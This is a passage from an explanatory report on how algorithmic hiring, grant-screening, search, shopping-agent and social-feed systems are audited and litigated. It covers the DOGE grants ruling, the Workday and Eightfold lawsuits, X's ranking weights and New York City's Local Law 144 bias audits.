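The accuracy of the labels made little difference to the ruling, because McMahon reasoned that DOGE had cancelled grants over a perceived connection with DEI, whether or not the connection existed. A precise definition might have saved the grant for the history of plastics, but cancelling the grant for the documentary about the Colfax Massacre would still have been unlawful. Testing labels against known answers, as researchers do, would have missed the main legal problem.

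Using one process for every grant also made it easier to challenge the decisions together. In 2011, the US Supreme Court rejected a nationwide class action against Walmart, where local supervisors had discretion over employment decisions. McMahon found that DOGE had applied a single, centralised process within a few days, so one ruling could cover everyone affected. Automated screening may make joint challenges easier elsewhere too, because people rejected through the same prompt or model can raise a common question in court.

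The judge ordered the government to withdraw the termination letters, but not to pay the grants immediately. The government appealed on July 6, 2026, and the case was still open in late August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. A higher court could reverse some or all of the legal conclusions, but the prompt, spreadsheets and testimony would still be useful evidence of how officials used the model.

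The record has gaps. McMahon's account of the labelling does not identify the version of ChatGPT or its settings, so nobody can repeat the labelling exactly. The plaintiffs also complained that officials had failed to preserve messages on Signal, an app that can delete messages automatically. McMahon criticised the officials' practices but imposed no penalty. The plaintiffs had won without the messages and had not shown that anyone got rid of them to keep them out of the case.

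### Mobley v. Workday and the liability of vendors

DOGE wrote its own prompt, but many employers buy a finished screening product. If that product discriminates, an applicant may not know whether to sue the employer or the vendor. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the vendor Workday in a federal court in California in 2023, claiming that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied.

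Workday denies this and says its customers control their hiring decisions. It also argued that US employment discrimination law did not apply to it, because it was neither Mobley's prospective employer nor an employment agency. The law also covers employers' agents, however. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday was an agent, because employers had delegated to it a task their own staff would traditionally perform, rejecting some applicants and advancing others. She dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency and the claims of intentional discrimination, but allowed the disparate impact claims to proceed.

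One practical argument for holding vendors liable is that a vendor can change a tool that hundreds of employers use, and it holds records from all of them. An applicant who had to sue each employer separately might never get enough data to show a pattern. But a vendor may not control the criteria, the cut-off or what a recruiter does with a score, so a court may have to work out which part of the process caused a disparity before it can decide who is responsible.

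In May 2025, Lin gave preliminary approval to a collective action under the federal law against age discrimination. The approval allows other applicants to be notified of the case and join it. The collective covers people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday's platform since September 24, 2020, and were denied employment recommendations. Workday told the court that its customers had rejected about 1.1 billion applications in that period. In July 2025, Lin expanded the collective to include applicants processed by HiredScore, a screening product Workday had acquired the year before.

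Preliminary approval means the applicants have a plausible claim in common. It is not a finding that the software discriminates, and Workday can ask the court to break up the collective once there is more evidence. The court has since considered claims under California law, and the case was still active in November 2026.

To prove disparate impact, an expert would have to compare the results of older and younger applicants. Many applications do not state the applicant's age, so the expert may have to estimate it from graduation dates or work history. Mistakes in those estimates can hide a real gap. Suppose a tool advances 20 percent of older applicants and 30 percent of younger ones, and the two groups are the same size. If the expert puts a random fifth of each group in the wrong category, the rates will appear to be 22 and 28 percent, and the apparent gap will be 6 points instead of 10.

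Establishing whom the software assessed is also difficult. Workday's customers choose which features to use, so a person can apply through its platform without receiving a score. Including those people could obscure the effect of the scoring tools, but counting only automatic rejections would miss applicants whom a recruiter passed over after they received a low score. Records of which features each employer had switched on, and what the recruiter saw, would help determine whom to include. Litigants can obtain these records through discovery, while an outsider who submits test applications sees only the final decision.

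The case is not specifically about language models. The period it covers began more than two years before ChatGPT's release, and Lin's rulings in 2024 and 2025 did not depend on what kind of model made the recommendations. A finding that Workday's tools discriminated would be only indirect evidence about language models, unless the experts separated the features that use language models from the other features.

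### Kistler v. Eightfold and the right to see a score

In January 2026, job seekers Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold, the recruitment-software company whose test of its own Match Score was described earlier. They argue that its assessments of applicants are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law best known for regulating credit reports. This claim does not require them to prove discrimination.

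The law also covers reports about a person's character or personal characteristics that a company supplies for employment decisions. If Eightfold's scores count as such reports, an employer would have to tell applicants that it intended to obtain one, and get their written permission. Before rejecting someone because of the report, the employer would have to give that person a copy. Eightfold would have to let applicants see their files and investigate any errors they reported.

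A central question is whether Eightfold assembles information about people and supplies it to others, as a credit bureau does, or only processes what applicants and employers give it, which would weaken the comparison. The plaintiffs allege that it uses information from outside the application and rates each applicant's likely success on a scale from 0 to 5. Eightfold has said that it relies on data from candidates and its customers and does not scrape social media.

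Access to their reports would help applicants correct mistakes that an audit of group averages cannot. If the parsing software had missed the SQL on our engineer's résumé, the engineer could see the omission and dispute it. Applicants could also pool their reports to look for differences between groups, although volunteers might not be typical of everyone the system scored. A report might still leave out how the model calculated the score, and an applicant would not see competitors' scores.

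Kistler's theory, like Mobley's, does not depend on the use of a language model. A ruling that Eightfold's scores are consumer reports could still affect companies that produce similar scores with a language model, if they gather and supply the information in a similar way.

### Cases that nobody brings

These lawsuits cannot show how common biased screening is. A case reaches court only if somebody suspects a problem, finds a lawyer and has a claim that the law recognises. The humanities grantees knew how much money they had lost, and national associations sued on behalf of their members. A rejected job applicant may receive only a standard email and not know whether software assessed the application. One lost interview is also hard to value and rarely worth the cost of a lawsuit.

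Lawyers can spread that cost by representing many people at once, but they still need a prospect of being paid. The lawyers in the grants case asked McMahon to reserve 15 percent of the grant money for possible fees. In August 2026 she reserved 2.5 percent, partly because money held back could not fund the work that NEH had approved. A case that could recover little money or depended on expensive statistical experts would be harder to finance.

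Even when someone sues, the evidence may stay private, because the parties can settle before discovery and a court can seal trade secrets. McMahon refused to keep two staff lists and an official's text messages confidential, because the public has a presumptive right to see documents that bear on a court's decision. A private vendor would have a stronger argument for protecting its source code or model weights.

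The cases that become public are also atypical. The process in Fox's case was unusually easy to reconstruct because his question was short, his testimony was candid and the spreadsheet preserved ChatGPT's answers. An employer that spread the same preference across a long prompt, a scoring formula and several recruiters would leave a record much harder to interpret.

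## Observation of AI search, shopping assistants and feeds

Researchers can study from outside how search engines, shopping assistants and social feeds rank things, without relying on a lawsuit to reveal it. They can run test accounts, collect records that users donate, or read code that the companies have published.

### Test accounts, donated records and published code

A test account, or sock puppet, imitates a user. Researchers control what it follows and watches, so they can compare accounts that differ in only one respect. It is difficult to make the imitation realistic enough. For *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), researchers created 25 TikTok accounts that posed as users aged 22 to 25. In a pilot, accounts that passively watched left-leaning or right-leaning election videos did not get a clearly political feed, so the researchers added active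 searches. From passive viewing alone, they might have concluded that TikTok does not personalise by politics.

*The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) used test accounts to separate a user's choices from the platform's. During the 2022 US midterm elections, it compared each account's algorithmic timeline with its chronological one. Each account's follows were the same for both timelines, so the comparison isolates what the recommender added or removed. Unlike real users, however, the accounts never liked or replied to anything. Twitter also restricted two of the 20 accounts, leaving 18 to analyse.

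Real users can donate records of what they see, for example by installing a browser extension that copies their feed. These records reflect years of personalisation that a new test account lacks. However, volunteers may not be typical users, and a browser extension misses what they read in a phone app. The records also leave out candidate posts that the service did not show.

Published code can reveal rules that outside observers would rarely see in action, but it may be incomplete or out of date. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, examined about 615,000 lines of code that the social network X had released by September 2025. They started with the timeline that users see and traced each piece of information back to its source. At 13 points they reached a model, list or setting that X had not released and could trace no further. They also found 36 settings that appeared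 only in abandoned code and could be mistaken for part of the current system.

Companies can change a service without telling anyone. Researchers can limit the problem by running test accounts at the same time, since accounts run a month apart may encounter different systems. Even then, accounts can encounter different versions if the company is testing several. Published code can also lag far behind the service. Elon Musk, X's owner, said in 2023 that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours, but Bekavac and Mayer count only two substantive updates to the public repository after its first release.

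### Which sources AI search cites

An AI search engine retrieves web pages, writes an answer and cites some of the pages. Google shows such answers, called AI Overviews, alongside its ordinary results, so researchers can compare the two for the same query.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) did this for health questions. Of 14,443 sources in the top five ordinary results, the AI Overviews also cited 6,412, or 44.4 percent. A common measure of overlap is the Jaccard similarity, the number of shared sources divided by the number in either set:

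*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

Across all the questions, the similarity is 6,412/31,688, or 0.20. This understates how similar the two systems are, because the AI Overviews cited more sources (23,657) than there were ordinary results. Even if they had cited every ordinary result, the similarity would have been only 0.61. Some of the extra sources may also have ranked just below the top five.

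The kind of source matters more to a patient than how much the two sets of results overlap. The ordinary search results included more academic health systems and government health services, while the AI Overviews cited more commercial health publishers. That suggests a shift towards less authoritative sources, although a commercial page can be accurate.

*User First Intelligence* (2026), a paper on search analytics, summarises several larger audits. One covered 55,393 queries and found that nearly 30 percent of the domains cited in AI Overviews were missing from the first page of ordinary results. Another compared Google Search, AI Overviews and Google's Gemini model on 11,500 queries. It found that the average similarity was below 0.2 and that the AI systems favoured content owned by Google. This could be self-preference, or a Google-owned site such as YouTube may have had the most useful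 page. Researchers could test this by asking people to rate the pages without telling them who owns them.

The assistant a reader uses also affects which news outlets they see. In an analysis of more than 366,000 citations, models from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google drew on different news sources.

Some of the pages that AI search engines cite were written by AI. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) used a detection program to estimate that about 16 percent of the unique sources cited by four AI search engines were AI-generated, though such programs make mistakes. Another audit found that, for questions that could affect a person's health or finances, AI Overviews cited AI-generated documents more often than human-written ones, even after allowing for how highly the search step had ranked them. This resembles the preference for machine-written résumés in hiring experiments,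 though the cause may differ.

*From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) notes that a system may visit pages that it does not cite, so its citations alone cannot show why a newspaper is missing. The system may have been unable to find the newspaper's article, or the model may have read it and chosen another source. The newspaper could fix a technical barrier to retrieval, but only the search company could correct a preference in the model. The company's retrieval logs would show whether the system had retrieved the article.

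### How shopping agents choose products

A shopping agent is a model that picks a product and can buy it for the user. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested three models in a mock online store, with no real customers or purchases.

Each page showed eight products in two rows of four, based on real Amazon listings for items such as toothpaste and fitness watches. The prompt asked for a good product for a typical person. For each of eight product categories, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page, shuffling the positions and randomly changing prices, ratings, review counts and badges. They then fitted a model that gives each product *j* a utility *U*ⱼ, the sum of the effects of all these features, such that

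P(agent picks *j*) = exp(*U*ⱼ) / [exp(*U*₁) + … + exp(*U*₈)].

The choice model extends the Bradley–Terry model from two options to eight. If a feature adds β to a product's utility, it multiplies the odds of selection by exp(β). An "Overall Pick" badge had a β of 1.06 for Claude Sonnet 4, so it multiplied the odds by 2.89. The badge would raise a 10 percent chance of selection (odds of 1 to 9) to 24.3 percent.

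The table shows how each change would affect a product that the agent otherwise picks 10 percent of the time. The figures for the top row and the price are calculated from the published coefficients.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Move from the bottom row to the top | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| Raise the rating by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
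| Add a "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Raise the price by 10 percent | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.3% |

A "Sponsored" label makes a model less likely to select a product, but an advertiser usually gets a better position too. For Claude and GPT-4.1, the benefit of moving to the top row would far outweigh the label's penalty. For Gemini, the two effects would nearly cancel out, and the chance of selection would rise only from 10 to about 10.8 percent.

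The models also differed by column, with GPT-4.1 choosing more often from the first, Claude from the two in the middle, and Gemini from the two on the right. Telling them to ignore position made little difference, and position still affected their choices when they received a text list instead of a picture of the page. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model went from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top. A seller could therefore lose sales after a model update without any change to the product or the shop.

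The effect of brand is harder to isolate. Claude chose one Fitbit watch 45 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent for the other two models, but the watches differed in more than brand. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) offered three models a real brand alongside invented ones with equal specifications. For products whose quality buyers can judge in advance, such as cables or batteries, the models chose the real brand in every valid trial. They switched as soon as another product showed any sign of better quality, so the name mattered mainly when products were otherwise equal. That could still shut out a new company whose product is only as good as the established one.

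The preference for certain positions and badges may be rational. In the experiment, they were random and unrelated to quality, but a real shop may put its best products first and reserve its badge for products with few returns. Allouah and colleagues found clearer mistakes when the products were identical except for one detail. GPT-4.1 missed a slightly cheaper product about 9 percent of the time, and in 28.7 percent of trials Claude missed a product rated 0.1 stars higher.

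The mock store had no pages with further product details, the agents knew nothing about the shopper, and all three models date from 2025. A later study, *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), again found a strong preference for products listed first. It measures each marketing cue by the price increase that the cue can offset. For the earlier results, the same calculation uses the ratio of the badge's coefficient to the size of the price coefficient: exp(1.060/1.623) − 1 = 0.92. An "Overall Pick" badge would therefore let a seller charge Claude 92 percent more without losing sales.

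An assistant can also influence shoppers who make the final choice themselves. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes two experiments with 2,012 people. A chatbot that actively promoted randomly chosen sponsored e-books persuaded far more people to select them than ordinary search placement did. When participants could keep their book or take a dollar, the chatbot and search groups did not differ significantly, so the experiments did not show that the persuaded shoppers ended up with books they valued less.

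### How X ranks posts

Grok is a language model from xAI, Musk's AI company. In the code from September 2025, a different model scored posts by default. The code could use Grok to label posts, for example as spam or violent, but the public settings had this switched off. X published a rewritten system in January 2026. According to X's own description, *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026, updated in May), the main feed now "ranks everything using a Grok-based transformer model".

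"Grok-based" means that X adapted the design of an earlier Grok model. The ranking model, called Phoenix, does not write an opinion of each post as a chatbot would. It uses what a person has previously liked, answered or shared to predict what they will do with a new post. The software then combines the predictions:

score = Σ weight(action) × P(action).

X released the weights for its ranking algorithm in August 2026, as Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* reported. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's guide to the code, lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report to moderators. If the model predicts a 10 percent chance of a like, a 1 percent chance of a reply and a 0.02 percent chance of a report, the like and the reply add 0.05 each. The report subtracts about 0.047, nearly half of their total.

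X's statement that it has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature" refers to the information the model uses to judge relevance. People still choose the weights and the rules applied afterwards. For instance, the software multiplies by 0.75 the scores of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow, and applies stricter visibility rules to those posts.

The published code still leaves out much of the live system. The May release includes only a miniature version of Phoenix, so outsiders can run the process but cannot reproduce a real user's feed. The August release omits the full model's trained weights and the prompts for the Grok-based tools that label posts. Researchers can therefore see that a "spam" label hides a post, but not how the tools decide which posts get that label.

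The weights also keep changing. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Peter Mick, who writes about each release for people trying to reach a larger audience, reports that the weight for "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 by December, while the weight for a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708. If all the predicted probabilities are equal, one "not interested" cancelled about 86 likes in August and about 79 by December. Mick also found that the switch for a rule against posts that fish for replies is not in the public code.

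Nobody outside the company can confirm that X runs the code it publishes. In July 2026, Musk promised to release the rest of the code and invite outside reviewers to check that it matches the live system, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

### Political effects of the feed

The strongest evidence on how X's feed affects political opinions comes from an experiment that predates the Grok-based ranking system. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned active US users to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. The study had 4,965 participants and used a browser extension to record what they saw, according to a press release from Nature Asia.

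Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They also became 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. The algorithm showed more conservative content and ranked traditional news outlets lower. Switching did not significantly change which party users identified with or how hostile they felt towards the other side.

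Switching the algorithm off had little effect on opinions. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, says this is because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. A study that only switched the algorithm off could have concluded that it had no influence.

Random assignment makes this strong evidence that the 2023 algorithm changed opinions, but it does not show whether today's feed has the same effect or favours the same side. The earlier effect could still persist, because the new model learns from users' past behaviour, including their interactions with accounts the old algorithm led them to follow. Repeating the experiment would test whether it does.

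### Bias, relevance and choice

A user's feed may be full of conservative posts because the user follows conservatives, because the posts are popular, or because the ranking favours them for another reason. Comparing the feed with a chronological one removes the effect of whom the user follows. But a chronological feed has its own bias towards people who post often. The 2023 experiment also shows that the algorithm can influence whom people choose to follow.

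Popularity is an equally uncertain defence against a charge of bias. X's formula ranks posts higher when people are likely to reply to them, but people reply to posts that anger them as well as posts they value, so a feed can predict replies accurately and still show users posts they would rather not see. Whether that counts as bias depends on the feed's purpose, which its users, advertisers and owner may disagree about.

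In 2023, if an author had a paid blue checkmark, X's code multiplied the score of their posts by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. The rule applied whatever the post said, so it favored paying customers regardless of relevance. Bekavac and Mayer found that the 2025 system no longer used this rule, but the ranking model still received each author's verification status. X could measure the effect of that status by scoring the same posts with the checkmark switched on and off, as auditors do when they change the names on résumés. Outsiders would need access to the live model to run this test.

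The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers the right to request non-public data from very large platforms if they need it to study systemic risks, such as harm to elections. The law neither mentions nor excludes source code, so it is unclear how much of a ranking system researchers can obtain. Even with a legal right to data, researchers depend on the platform's cooperation. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the law, one of which concerned researchers' access to data.

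The data that platforms provide may not match what users saw. Twitter's data service for outside developers and researchers never included users' algorithmic timelines. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) compared posts shown to test accounts on TikTok and Instagram with what the platforms' research services returned, in some cases months later. In the meantime, users could have deleted posts or made their accounts private, and moderators could have removed posts, so a missing post doesn't prove that the platform withheld it. But a researcher who relied on the service alone would not know that users had seen the missing post.

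Privacy also limits access, because researchers need to know who wrote each post to find out whether a feed disadvantages a particular group. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) used posts linked to the identities of survey respondents, and its ethics approval prevents the researchers from publishing that data. Other teams can inspect the code and run it on an invented example, but they cannot check the result on the original posts. X's new "Under the Hood" page offers a partial alternative, because active users can download a file showing which labels X has applied to their account or posts. If users agreed to share these files along with their age, race or politics, researchers could test whether X applies the labels more often to some groups.

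## Bias audits required by law

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires employers that use certain hiring software to commission a bias audit every year and publish a summary of it. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that the law was the first in the world to require published audits of commercial algorithms, so it provides the longest record of how such a requirement works.

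### Which tools the law covers

New York City's AI hiring law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to "substantially assist or replace" a person's discretion in screening job applicants or employees seeking promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion that people had reached.

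A language model that scores résumés can easily fall outside this definition. If a recruiter gives the score no more weight than an interview, the employer doesn't need an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether they need one, so an outsider who finds no audit on a company's website can't tell whether the company is breaking the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

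*Automated Employment Decision Tools* (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2023) explains that the law also excludes software that searches a résumé bank or invites people to apply, because those people have not yet applied for a specific job. An embedding search of a recruiter's database could therefore pass over thousands of people without the law requiring an audit.

### How to calculate an impact ratio

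The auditor calculates a selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 60 of 200 men and 40 of 200 women, the rates are 30 and 20 percent, and the women's impact ratio is 20/30, or 0.67.

US federal agencies have generally treated a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 as evidence of a disparity that needs explaining. This four-fifths guideline is a rule of thumb, not the legal definition of discrimination, and it doesn't account for sample size. Selection rates of 6 in 20 and 4 in 20 give a ratio of 0.67, but changing one decision in each group could make the rates equal.

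An impact ratio close to 1 does not rule out disparate treatment. Selection rates of 51 and 49 percent give a ratio of 0.96, which passes comfortably. Suppose those rates came from an experiment with 1,000 pairs of applications, identical except for a white or a Black name. The tool advanced both candidates in 480 pairs, only the white-named candidate in 30, and only the Black-named candidate in 10. McNemar's test, described earlier, gives (20 − 1)²/40, or about 9.0, well above the 3.84 threshold. The experiment would therefore detect a preference that the impact ratio does not flag.

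A low ratio doesn't prove disparate treatment, because the groups may differ in their qualifications. To find out why the rates differ, an auditor would need a paired experiment or evidence of how well the scores predict performance, but the law requires neither.

For tools that produce scores, the audit reports the share of each group that scored above the median. An employer that interviews only the top tenth of applicants could have a much larger disparity than the audit shows. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1. If 14 men and six women have the top 20 scores, the ratio of their interview rates is 0.43.

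The published summary must include the number of applicants, the rates and the ratios for each group, the source of the data, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. The required audit does not cover age or disability, so it would provide no evidence on the age claims in the lawsuit against Workday.

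At least ten business days before using such a tool, employers must also tell applicants who live in the city that they will use it and which qualifications or characteristics it assesses. They don't have to explain individual decisions. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio or require an employer to stop using a tool with a bad audit result, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

### What employers have published

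In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports. Only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies had a published audit, although more than 98 percent use applicant-tracking software. Many of those systems may not meet the city's definition, so the gap doesn't measure how many companies break the law.

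Of the 116 audits, 53 percent had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had earlier found that 96 percent of the individual ratios in 13 reports were above 0.8. These findings are largely consistent because a full audit can contain 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations. If each ratio had an independent 4 percent chance of falling below 0.8, about 61 percent of full audits would contain at least one that did.

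Gerchick and colleagues found low ratios only in comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, not in comparisons of men and women alone. In 41 percent of the sets of results with a low ratio, the tool selected a non-white group at less than four-fifths of the rate for white applicants. The rest showed no clear pattern.

The researchers found 2024 follow-ups for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers may have stopped using the tool and so no longer needed an audit. Others replaced the old report with a new one at the same web address, which makes it hard to see whether results have improved. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers keep old audits online and that the city collect them in one place.

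### Missing demographic data

Many applicants decline to state their race or sex, and some employers don't ask. In 83 percent of the audits, this information was missing for some applicants. Several audits left more applicants out of the calculation than they included.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing people could change a result. If *x* applicants have no recorded race, a group's true selection rate must lie between two limits:

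selected / (applicants + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + *x*) / (applicants + *x*).

The lower limit for a group's ratio assumes that all the people whose group is unknown belong to this group and that the tool rejected them. The upper limit assumes that it selected them all. For example, a tool might select 30 percent of white applicants and 54 of 200 Black applicants, or 27 percent, for a ratio of 0.90. If the race of another 100 applicants is unknown, the Black selection rate could be from 54/300 to 154/300, and the ratio from 0.60 to 1.71.

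On this calculation, 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.8. That is a worst case, and the researchers acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the known ones, the figure fell to 28 percent. Even so, a reader of these audits often can't tell whether a tool meets the guideline.

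The city doesn't allow auditors to estimate missing data on race or sex, for instance from people's names. Estimates that put people in the wrong group can hide a real disparity, but so can leaving out people whose data is missing. If the rules permitted it, an audit could report figures with and without the estimates, clearly labelled.

### Audits of pooled or invented data

The city lets an auditor combine data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer may rely on the combined audit if it contributed data or is using the tool for the first time. Pooling gives small employers enough data for a meaningful calculation, but it can hide a problem at one of them.

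Suppose one employer's tool advances 40 of 100 white applicants and 20 of 100 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.50. Other employers use the same tool with different criteria and advance 360 of 900 applicants in each group. The combined rates are 40 percent for white applicants and 38 percent for Black applicants, a ratio of 0.95, and the first employer can post that figure on its website. The pymetrics data described earlier showed a similar effect in real applications.

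JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue. Gerchick and colleagues think these audits probably include results from the same calculations, which the rules allow. But the reports don't make clear how much of the data came from each company, so an applicant to one company learns little about how that company uses the tool.

An auditor may use test data when real data are too scarce, but the city sets no standards for test data. About 16 percent of the reports used test data. In at least one, a random-number generator produced the applicants' scores. Random scores give every group similar results whatever the real tool does, so such an audit could not detect bias. The city could require planted controls, the disparities of known size described earlier, to check that an audit can detect bias.

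### Who chooses the auditor

An auditor counts as independent under the city's rules if they don't work for the employer or the vendor, had no part in developing, distributing or using the tool, and have no significant financial interest in either company. Auditors don't need a licence or the city's approval. The employer or the vendor can choose and pay the auditor, and can hire a different one the next year, which gives auditors a reason to avoid upsetting clients.

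The audit market is small, and three firms, Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI, produced more than half of the reports. Nearly all the employers that published a second audit kept the same auditor. One auditor stated whether each tool had "passed" various standards, even where most applicants' demographic data were missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

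Client influence could explain this, but so could selective publication. An employer that receives a bad audit can drop the tool and then has no duty to publish, so published audits would look better than the full set even if every auditor were honest. If auditors had to send every audit to the city, including those for tools that employers abandoned, researchers could separate the two explanations. The city could also assign auditors and collect the fee itself, which would weaken the incentive to please a client.

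### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review that found New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective. The city relied mainly on complaints and received only two in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an article from an IT company.

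The Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to 311, the city's public helpline, and nine never reached the right department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that was allegedly breaking the law. The city also asks people who complain for the name and type of the tool, which applicants are unlikely to know if they received no notice.

The department checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff later checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as audit quality and auditor independence. Researchers had identified these companies by their published audits, so neither figure covers employers that failed to publish a required audit.

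Timko and Schmidt, who work for DCI, a company that sells these audits, describe the city's reply in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations and cited limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and more use of the city's technical experts, and accepted another in part. It refused to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

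Those refusals undercut the department's defence, because an agency that receives almost no complaints and doesn't search for violations has little basis for saying violations are rare. Its approach may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with a larger budget, more staff, a research division and an interest in algorithmic decisions. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day. *Local Law 25 of 2026* also requires a study of how these tools affect employees.

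### The federal dispute over disparate impact

The impact ratio comes from the law on disparate impact, which the US government is now trying to narrow. The Supreme Court first recognised this kind of discrimination in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, and Congress later wrote it into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against job discrimination.

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to move away from the theory of disparate impact. The order led the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, to drop the theory in their own civil rights work, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026).

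On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) declared that the EEOC's 1978 guidelines on disparate impact, which include the four-fifths rule, are unconstitutional. The office accepts unequal results as a way "to smoke out intentional discrimination" (quoted in Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional*, 2026), but not as a sufficient basis for liability when there is no strong sign of intent.

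The memorandum would also make these cases much harder to win. Title VII requires an employer to justify a practice once applicants have shown that it causes a disparity. The Office of Legal Counsel instead presumes that selection procedures such as aptitude tests and background checks are related to the job. Applicants would have to prove that the specific practice caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative would cause a smaller one. To prove this about a language model, they would probably need access to the tool and its data, which vendors rarely give.

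The best argument for the government's position is that employers may discriminate by race to avoid a bad ratio. The Justice Department says the guidelines pressured them to do so, because they could be liable for unequal results whatever their intentions. The risk is real, as a 2009 Supreme Court case showed. The Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better than minority candidates.

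An employer can reduce a disparity without treating anyone differently by race. Title VII forbids employers to use different cut-off scores for different races. If an audit shows that penalising employment gaps excludes more women, and the gaps don't predict performance, the employer can drop the penalty for everyone.

A test based on intent also suits software poorly. A recruiter who buys a screening tool may not want to exclude anyone or know that the model gives applicants lower scores for their dialect or a gap in employment. Applicants would lose the same interviews whether or not anyone intended it. The dispute is partly about whether the law should punish prejudice or remove unjustified barriers.

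*The Death of Disparate Impact*, from Epstein Becker Green, points out that the memorandum binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a statute. Applicants can still sue under Title VII and under state and local laws. But courts may adopt the memorandum's reasoning, and Bloomberg Government reports that the memorandum makes it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing for disparities. An employer in New York City must keep testing if Local Law 144 covers its tool.

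### What other laws require

Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in employment decisions if it has a discriminatory effect, whether or not they intended it. The law also bans using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. The state requires employers to give notice that they use AI, but it has postponed the detailed rules (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*).

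Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required companies to prevent algorithmic discrimination and carry out impact assessments. The AI company xAI challenged the law, and on April 27, 2026, a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). In May, the state replaced the act with a narrower law that drops both duties. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's challenge delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

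Colorado's new law applies when software "materially influences" an important decision, such as one about a job. It requires notice, an explanation, a chance to correct mistakes and human review, according to Particle's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules*. The law also voids contract terms that make someone else pay for a company's own discriminatory use of a tool (Holland & Knight, 2026). A vendor and an employer therefore can't settle all questions of liability by contract.

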